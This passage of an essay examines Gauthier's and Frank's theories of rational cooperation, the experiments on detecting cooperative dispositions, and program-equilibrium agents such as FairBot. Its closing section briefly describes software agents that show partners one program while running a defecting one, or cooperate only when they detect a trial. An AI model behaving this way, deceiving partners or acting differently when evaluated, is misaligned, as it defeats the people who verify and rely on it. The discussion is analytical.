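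The limit can still prevent good bargains. In another version of the harvest, Gauthier supposes that exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer who promises to return it and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The farmer expects 6.4 from the exchange, so he has reason to promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0, and he will then be free to break it. His neighbour, who foresees this, expects only 8 from helping and stays at home to get 9.

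Gauthier tests his account on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A perceptive donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin the next morning, which would make you miserably ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink in the morning, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention at night. Gauthier says that you should drink, and that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin." He argues that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin, if that convinced the donor, and that simply deciding to drink it is less trouble.

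The comparison with the straps is weaker than it seems, because a person strapped to a couch has nothing left to decide in the morning, while someone who has only made up their mind must still pick up the glass. Parfit answers that the benefit came from the intention, and that the drinking is an unwelcome side effect. Gauthier has good grounds for preferring his way of deliberating over a lifetime, but they don't settle whether the drinker has a reason to drink at eight in the morning. If Parfit is right, a self-interested person needs something other than a belief about rationality, such as the emotions Frank describes, to keep promises that no longer benefit them.

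### Threats and revenge

A person who gives an assurance has to act on it after it has worked, whereas a person who makes a threat has to act on it only after it has failed. Gauthier illustrates the difference with two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, knowing that the other will maintain it alone if he has to. The second farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will have no usable lane. That is worse for him than doing all the work himself, which he would have done if he had made no threat. By Gauthier's rule it is irrational to carry out the threat, so a rational farmer can't sincerely make it. Gauthier acknowledges that this undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

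Gauthier again counts some threats as rational when they are part of a policy. A firm that retaliates against price-cutting may lose money each time it does so, but still be better off than it would have been without the policy. He still considers what he calls an apocalyptic threat irrational, because carrying it out would lose more than the whole policy had gained. Parfit's revised story remains a problem for this rule. If ignoring threats once saved the man's life, then even if he dies over the coconut now, he is better off than he would have been without the policy, so under the rule he should refuse.

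Frank does not need to separate guilt from anger in this way. His explanation requires only that people with a temper do better on average than people without one. Suppose that out of a hundred hot-tempered people, 99 gain 2 units each because nobody dares to cheat them, and the last loses 50 in a fight. Their average gain is about 1.5 units, so the temper can spread. Gauthier would tell the hundredth person not to fight, since they would lose far more than they ever gained from their temper. Frank can explain why that person fights anyway. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, he opens his book with the Hatfield family's massacre of some of their enemies, the McCoys. Explaining the massacre doesn't make it reasonable, and his theory doesn't require it to be.

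### From maximizing to optimizing

By 2013 Gauthier had stopped trying to base constraint on maximization. "Twenty-Five On", written for his book's anniversary, calls the orthodox theory of rational choice mistaken. Paul Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, quotes him rejecting the "dogma" that an individual's action is rational only if it maximizes. His new theory starts from the combined outcome of everyone's choices. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since both parties could move from 2 to 4. Gauthier now holds that rational people do their part in a plan that leaves everyone better off than if each had chosen the best reply to the others. In his *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), a social contract sets the terms of cooperation where the invisible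 hand fails to produce a Pareto-optimal outcome.

Many plans would leave both parties better off, including the lottery that gives one of them 2.2 and the other 4.9. Gauthier therefore still needs a principle of fairness to arrive at 4 each. He keeps his old one, which maximizes the smallest share of the possible gain.

Parfit's objection no longer applies directly, since Gauthier has stopped arguing that helping is rational because Jones benefited from becoming a helper. But an opportunist can now agree that both farmers do better if both aim at an optimal outcome, and then point out that he does better still if only Smith does. Gauthier's later essays respond by comparing cooperation to friendship. Someone who cares only about his own benefit can't be a true friend, so he can't get the benefits of friendship. In the same way, a true cooperator treats having made a promise as a reason to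 keep it. This brings Gauthier closer to Frank, whose conscientious cook isn't calculating either. It also makes individual benefit only one of several sources of reasons, which will not persuade a Foole who recognizes no other.

### Binmore, Ross and Dumouchel

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore lists both Frank and Gauthier among those who believe that people can reliably signal their dispositions, through involuntary facial expressions or otherwise. He calls this belief the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and remarks that any newspaper contains innumerable accounts of successful deceit. In 1994 he had also made a logical objection to constrained maximization that would stand even if people were bad liars.

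The objection depends on what the numbers in a payoff table mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that utility summarizes how a person is disposed to choose, rather than measuring a hidden quantity such as pleasure. So if a player's utility is 6 for betraying a cooperator and 4 for cooperating with one, she would choose betrayal. Someone who would knowingly cooperate with a cooperator has different utilities and is playing a different game. Letting players read each other's dispositions doesn't change this. If they can bind themselves to a disposition and display it before they act, a full description of the game has to include those moves. In that larger game, a player who binds herself to cooperate is maximizing her utility. If nothing binds her, she still faces the original payoffs when she acts, and she defects.

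Gauthier can reject the definition. He can say that people rank outcomes in one way and choose by another principle, and that constrained maximizers do this. The argument would then show that he has left standard game theory, as he later said himself, but not that he was wrong to leave. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden sees significant similarities between constrained maximization and Schelling's and D. H. Hodgson's analyses of coordination games. In Hodgson's Hi-Lo game, two players do well if both choose High, less well if both choose Low, and badly if they differ. High looks like the obvious choice. But under the usual principle of choosing the best reply, a player who expects the other to choose Low should also choose Low, so on Hodgson's view the principle can't explain why rational players choose High.

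In *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (*Rationality and Society*, 2004), Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel use Binmore's objection against Frank. They argue that Frank must be read as endorsing a version of constrained maximization, especially given his later revisions, and that games allowing it make no consistent mathematical sense. They also reject his picture of emotions as inner states, and see them as social signals that depend on conventions and help people settle which of several possible games to play. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination*, a forerunner of the article, suggests that these signals are especially useful in bargaining, where they convey how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Ross and Dumouchel conclude that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

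The logical objection has little force against Frank if feelings count as part of what his agents want, as they do in his first paper. The material payoffs can then form a prisoner's dilemma while the utilities, with guilt included, form the assurance game in the table above. An honest cook who turns down a kickback doesn't act against her preferences. The objection would apply only if Frank claimed that she preferred the kickback even after counting the guilt and still refused it, which his theory doesn't require.

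When the payoff table includes guilt, Frank and his critics agree more than their exchange suggests, since both describe emotions as operating in an assurance game. They still disagree about how people know they are in one. A conventional signal is enough if everyone feels guilt and only needs to know that others will cooperate. But people who feel no guilt still get a payoff of 6 from betrayal, and these mimics could easily copy a conventional signal.

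Frank's reply in the same issue defended the claim that people can detect sincerity. The title of Ross and Dumouchel's rejoinder, *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004), fits their view that emotions aren't inner states for an observer to discover. If sincerity is consistent conduct, people can learn about it by watching someone over time, but this won't help with a stranger. Whether people can read a stranger's sincerity is a question for experiment.

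Binmore agrees with the sceptics that people cooperate in single encounters out of habits formed in repeated ones. He reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate when they first play a prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory. In related experiments on contributing to a common fund, about 90 per cent give nothing after repeated play. This decline counts against the idea that guilt makes people cooperate whatever others do, but it is easier to reconcile with guilt about betraying cooperators. With the payoffs above, someone whose guilt is equivalent to losing 3 units would stop cooperating once she thought fewer than two-thirds of the others were cooperating. The decline alone therefore doesn't show whether the early cooperators had a conscience or a habit.

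### When evolution and reason agree

Some hope to join the two projects by arguing that evolution produces the dispositions that reason recommends. In one version, groups with cooperative norms outcompete other groups, and within the cooperative groups, people who can feel guilt and shame do better than people who can't. These people end up disposed to keep agreements with others who keep theirs, much as Gauthier advises.

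If this history is right, it would give Gauthier's argument factual support, since evolution might have produced the kind of population the argument requires. It might also explain how people acquire a disposition that few could adopt by calculation alone.

Even if evolution explains why people are disposed to keep commitments, that would not show that acting on the disposition is rational. A trait can spread because it benefits the people who have it on average, or because it benefits their group, but Gauthier has to show that each person has reason to keep their word. Evolution may also have given us blood feuds and hostility to outsiders, and nobody thinks that justifies them. It could have left people firmly convinced that they must keep their word whether or not Gauthier's argument is sound, so the strength of their conviction is no evidence that the argument is sound.

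## Whether dispositions can be detected, in people and in software agents

In 1993 Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested his claim about detection by bringing 99 people into the laboratory in groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that every member would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make non-binding promises to cooperate. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, half the figures used for the farmers. Participants also predicted each other's choices, and their 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

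In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay report three attempts to repeat this result. They measure skill by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that the player predicts it from someone who defects. Guesswork gives a ratio of 1. They found no skill in their first study. They wondered whether small differences in method were to blame, so they designed the second to follow the original more closely. Players beat chance in both the second and third studies. They then pooled all three with the original experiment and two earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012).

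| Study | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes and fours | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10–20 minutes, in twos and threes | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
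| All six studies pooled | | | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

People seem to have some skill at predicting whether a partner will cooperate, though the studies disagree considerably about how much. The pooled figure excludes players who said they would defect, since their partners always believed them. Players may not have seen these games as single encounters, however. As Sparks and colleagues point out, students who have just spent half an hour talking to others from the same university may suspect that their choices will have consequences after the game. In the third study, which has the highest ratio, players learned what their partners had chosen. Some of the skill may therefore lie in predicting how people behave when their reputation is at stake, whereas Frank and Gauthier need people to predict behavior when it is not.

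### Announced and unannounced games

In all six experiments the participants knew about the game before they talked, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to feign honesty. This makes the test a fair one for Frank, because a sign that works only when nobody is trying to fake it would be useless to the restaurant partners. But knowing about the game also allowed participants to promise to cooperate. A listener could attend to how someone made that promise, and may have been detecting a lie about this particular game rather than a general disposition.

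In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) prevented promises by telling students about the game only after they had talked. They put 105 students into groups of three strangers of the same sex, who chatted for ten minutes. Each student then learned that they had a separate 3 dollars to keep or hand over for each of the other two, and that the experimenters would double whatever they handed over. The payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0 dollars have the same proportions as the farmers' payoffs.

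Sixty-six per cent of the choices were cooperative. Participants correctly guessed what each partner had done to them 109 times out of 206, when chance would have produced 108.1 correct guesses. About 87 per cent of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to that partner. Making their own choice first may have encouraged this. Outsiders who watched a video of the conversation without knowing about the game did slightly better, with 228 correct guesses out of 409 against an expected 210.4, just short of statistical significance.

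Manson and colleagues also counted four gestures that DeSteno and colleagues had linked to selfish play in 2012: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None of these gestures predicted who would defect. In one analysis, participants expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation, as they would if such people could charm others and mimic cooperators. The effect was no longer reliable once the analysis included the gestures, so it is at most weak evidence of mimicry.

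The null result refutes neither Frank, whose cook and manager would discuss the restaurant before going into business, nor Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers also know what they are agreeing to. But both describe a disposition that governs a whole class of situations, and one might expect ten minutes of ordinary conversation to reveal something of it. The experiments suggest that people are better at judging someone's intentions about a particular deal, once it has been proposed, than at judging a general disposition.

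Frank's model also requires people to use their impressions to choose partners who will cooperate. To the experimenters' surprise, participants in an experiment in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* were more likely to reject people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. Güth and Ockenfels had already concluded in *Evolutionary Norm Enforcement* (2000) that experiments do not consistently support the ability to detect dispositions that Frank and Gauthier assume, and the later studies have not overturned that judgement.

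### From better than chance to good enough

Even if the pooled result is right, it falls well short of Gauthier's condition on p/q. Suppose people trust 80 per cent of the cooperators they meet. With an odds ratio of 2.19, they will also trust about 65 per cent of the defectors. If two constrained maximizers judge independently, the probability that they trust each other, p, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A straightforward maximizer exploits anyone who trusts him, so q is about 0.65. The ratio is therefore about 1, but it must exceed 2 in any population and 3 in an evenly mixed one.

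Gauthier's formula is a little harsh here, since it omits one-sided trust between constrained maximizers. Let a be the chance that a constrained maximizer trusts a cooperator and d the chance that she trusts a defector, with r again the share of constrained maximizers. Counting every combination at the farmers' payoffs, she expects

2 + 2ra − 2(1 − r)d,

and a straightforward maximizer expects 2 + 4rd. She does better if a/d is greater than 1 + 1/r, which is the old threshold with a simpler ratio on the left. But 0.80/0.65 is still only about 1.2. In an evenly mixed population she would average 2.15 and he would average 3.3.

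She could raise the ratio a/d by being warier, but it can never exceed the odds ratio, and it comes close only when she trusts almost nobody. With an odds ratio of 2.19, constrained maximization could be advantageous only where more than 84 per cent of people already practised it, and even then the wariness required would leave them with little cooperation. The players observed by Sparks and colleagues were too trusting, expecting more cooperation than they got.

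People who know each other well might predict each other better, but there is little evidence. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, while those in the first study by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance. Long acquaintance would also bring in the history and reputation that Frank and Gauthier both try to do without.

Modest skill at judging others is more useful to Frank's cooperators than to Gauthier's, because Frank's can turn a partner down and look for another. If half the population are cooperators, a favourable impression raises the chance that a person is a cooperator from 50 to 55 per cent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 36 per cent. A cooperator who avoids people she distrusts will therefore be cheated somewhat less often. Defectors still make a favourable impression about two times in three, and this much skill would not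 help cooperation start when cooperators are rare.

### Models in which detection evolves

Economists have also asked whether people would keep detecting each other's dispositions if doing so took resources. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (1998), Güth and Kliemt set out a method that fits Frank's theory well. In their model, people choose rationally according to their preferences, which may include a dislike of cheating, and the material results of their choices determine which preferences spread.

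Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, let the ability to detect a conscience evolve alongside conscience itself. They use a trust game like the farmers'. Both players get 2 if the first player doesn't trust the second, and 4 if he does and the second rewards his trust. If the second player exploits it, he gets 6 and the first gets nothing. Each person plays each role half the time. Some people can tell exactly who is trustworthy, but this ability reduces their payoff by C in either role. The rest know only what share of the population is trustworthy, and trust everyone if that share is above one half.

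Detection is most useful when half the population is trustworthy, because the share is then least useful for predicting whether someone is trustworthy. Even then, detection gains the first player only 1 unit, and a person moves first only half the time, so detectors can't prosper unless C, the cost of detection, is below 0.5. If C is 0.25, the population has a balance point at which 75 per cent of people are trustworthy and half of them are detectors, but it circles this point indefinitely and never settles there. When nearly everyone is trustworthy, detectors gain less than C and become rarer. Exploiters then multiply, which makes detection worthwhile again. The population would settle, as it does in Frank's simple model, if people could choose when to scrutinize a partner.

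Güth and colleagues also allow for errors in detection. Suppose everyone tries to detect, and trusts trustworthy people with probability a and exploiters with probability d, as before. A trustworthy second player then expects 2 + 2a and an exploiter expects 2 + 4d. Trustworthiness can grow only if a is more than twice d, which is the same minimum ratio as in Gauthier's inequality. With the laboratory results of a = 0.80 and d = 0.65, trustworthy people would get 3.6 and exploiters 4.6, and trustworthiness would die out.

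A court might take the place of detection in a large, anonymous society. In the model of Güth and Ockenfels, a deal can fail because one party cheated or through bad luck. The court doesn't know which, only how trustworthy people are on average, and it orders compensation if cheating is the more likely cause. If bad luck ruins one deal in ten and the compensation at least cancels the gain from cheating, the share of trustworthy people settles at about 89 per cent, even though nobody can tell who is trustworthy. A court that convicted every time would do less to sustain conscience, because honest and dishonest people would then behave alike and honesty would bring no advantage.

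### Players who think that others can read them

A person may also cooperate because she believes that others can read her, whether or not they can. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this belief to explain why people cooperate even in anonymous games. In the model, a player who intends to cooperate considers defecting instead. She thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β if she does not switch. If she does switch, she thinks the other will notice with probability α and defect in response.

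With the farmers' payoffs, she expects 4β if she cooperates. If she switches, the chance that the other cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so she expects 2 + 4(1 − α)β. Cooperating is at least as good if αβ is at least one half. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in the full version of *Translucent Players*, prove that in general αβb must be at least c, where b is the benefit a cooperator gives the other player and c is what she gives up to provide it. In the farmers' game, b is 4 and c is 2. A farmer who puts α at 0.6 and β at 0.9 will cooperate, since she expects 3.6 from cooperating and 3.44 from switching. If she puts β at 0.8 instead, she expects 3.2 from cooperating and 3.28 from switching, so she defects.

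A player who cooperates only because she thinks her face would reveal a plan to defect is still a straightforward maximizer. She cooperates because of this belief, not because she has the disposition Gauthier describes. The belief may well be false. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and others in which liars overestimated how easily people could detect their lies, and they suggest that people carry beliefs from face-to-face dealings into laboratories where nobody can see them. This could explain a good deal of cooperation without anyone being skilled at detection, but a person who discovered how poorly others read her would have no further reason to cooperate. The belief also gives Jones no reason to return Smith's help, because Jones acts second and nothing Smith then notices in his face can undo the help already given.

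*Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (Nautilus, 2026) describes a simulation by the physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel in which individuals recognize an opponent's group and can cooperate with some groups and cheat others. Cheats take over within about 500 generations if individuals must treat all opponents alike, but cooperation appears without any further mechanism if they can discriminate. One group dominates until a mutant displaces it after a chaotic transition, and the pattern repeats. The model bears on detection only indirectly, because its agents recognize which group an opponent belongs to, while Frank's and Gauthier's must recognize what an opponent will do. Morozov leaves agents that disguise their features, the counterparts of Frank's mimics, to future research.

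### Programs that read each other

Two computer programs can be fully transparent to each other, which people never are. Writing a constrained maximizer as a program exposes a circularity that is easy to miss in prose. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those who will cooperate with it, so it has to predict what its partner will do. If the partner is also a constrained maximizer, its choice depends on what the first will do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules, so the rules alone don't determine which will happen. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever reaches a decision. Having a program cooperate with "agents like me" doesn't help, because being like it means cooperating with agents like it.

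The philosopher Peter Danielson treated detection as a programming problem in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote the players as short programs that could read each other's code before they moved, and had them play one another. His conditional cooperator behaves much as Gauthier recommends, but another program, the reciprocal cooperator, does better. It cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own. Two reciprocal cooperators get 4 each, as constrained maximizers would. Against an unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 6, while the constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 4. This is a problem for Gauthier because his argument for constraint over opportunism also seems to favour exploiting unconditional cooperators.

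The simplest way to avoid this circularity is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, which it can recognize by comparing the two texts without running either. J. V. Howard described such a program in 1988. If both sides submit it, both get 4, and anyone who submits a different program against it gets at most 2. Moshe Tennenholtz later called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by submitting something else. But two programs with the same policy will defect on each other if their texts differ by a single character.

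*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. An unconditional defector can't exploit FairBot, since no valid proof will show that the defector cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement.

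If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it, and because it shows that the other cooperates, each would cooperate too. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. They can have different source code as long as they use the same formal logic. The original argument puts no limit on how long the programs search, but Andrew Critch has since extended it to searches of limited length.

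Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses randomness to break the circle. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but at every level there is a 5 per cent chance that the chain stops, so it runs for about 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and each level above copies it, so the two programs always cooperate and get 4 each. Against an unconditional defector, the program averages 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it would get by always defecting, and the defector averages 2.2.

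These programs show that constrained maximization is a coherent policy. They also bear on Binmore's objection that a full description of the game must include any move by which players bind themselves, which here is submitting a program. The players are ordinary maximizers who choose a program because it gets them 4 instead of 2, and the program then runs as written. Nobody has to show that it is rational for the program to cooperate when it acts, because by then there is nothing left to decide. Gauthier wanted to show that cooperating is rational at the moment of action even for people, who can reconsider.

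### What carries over to software agents

For a software agent, readable code can replace blushing as evidence of a disposition. A programmer could give an agent a preference against betraying cooperators, as in Frank's solution, or leave its preferences alone and constrain how it chooses, as in Gauthier's. Anyone able to analyse the code could check for either. However, Frank's account of why honest signals are hard to fake doesn't apply to software, because it depends on muscles and glands that people don't control. Manson and colleagues recount that when DeSteno's team had a humanoid robot make the four supposedly untrustworthy gestures, people expected it to hand over less money. The robot had no untrustworthy disposition, and its operators could just as easily have made it look honest.

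Reading an agent's code reveals its disposition only if that is the code the agent runs. A software mimic could show its partner a FairBot and then run a program that defects, earning 6 just as a person would with a false blush. The proofs assume that this can't happen. In practice, both sides might have a trusted referee run their programs, or use hardware that certifies what it is running, but then cooperation depends on the referee or the hardware as well as on the agents' dispositions. The owner must also be unable to replace the program after the other side has committed itself, or the software will be in the same position as Jones once the crop is in.

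A partner that has the right code may still be unable to tell what the program will do. No general method can predict this from code alone for every possible program, so FairBot will sometimes defect on a program that would have cooperated, because it finds no proof of cooperation. Running the other program on trial cases is easier, but a program that can distinguish a trial from a real deal could cooperate only in trials.

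Some agents may also be able to read others well while concealing their own policy. Gauthier's argument gives such an agent reason to constrain itself only towards those who could tell if it planned to defect. Better detection would protect the people it could otherwise deceive, but only if they had something to offer, because a constrained maximizer cooperates only when she gains from the joint result.
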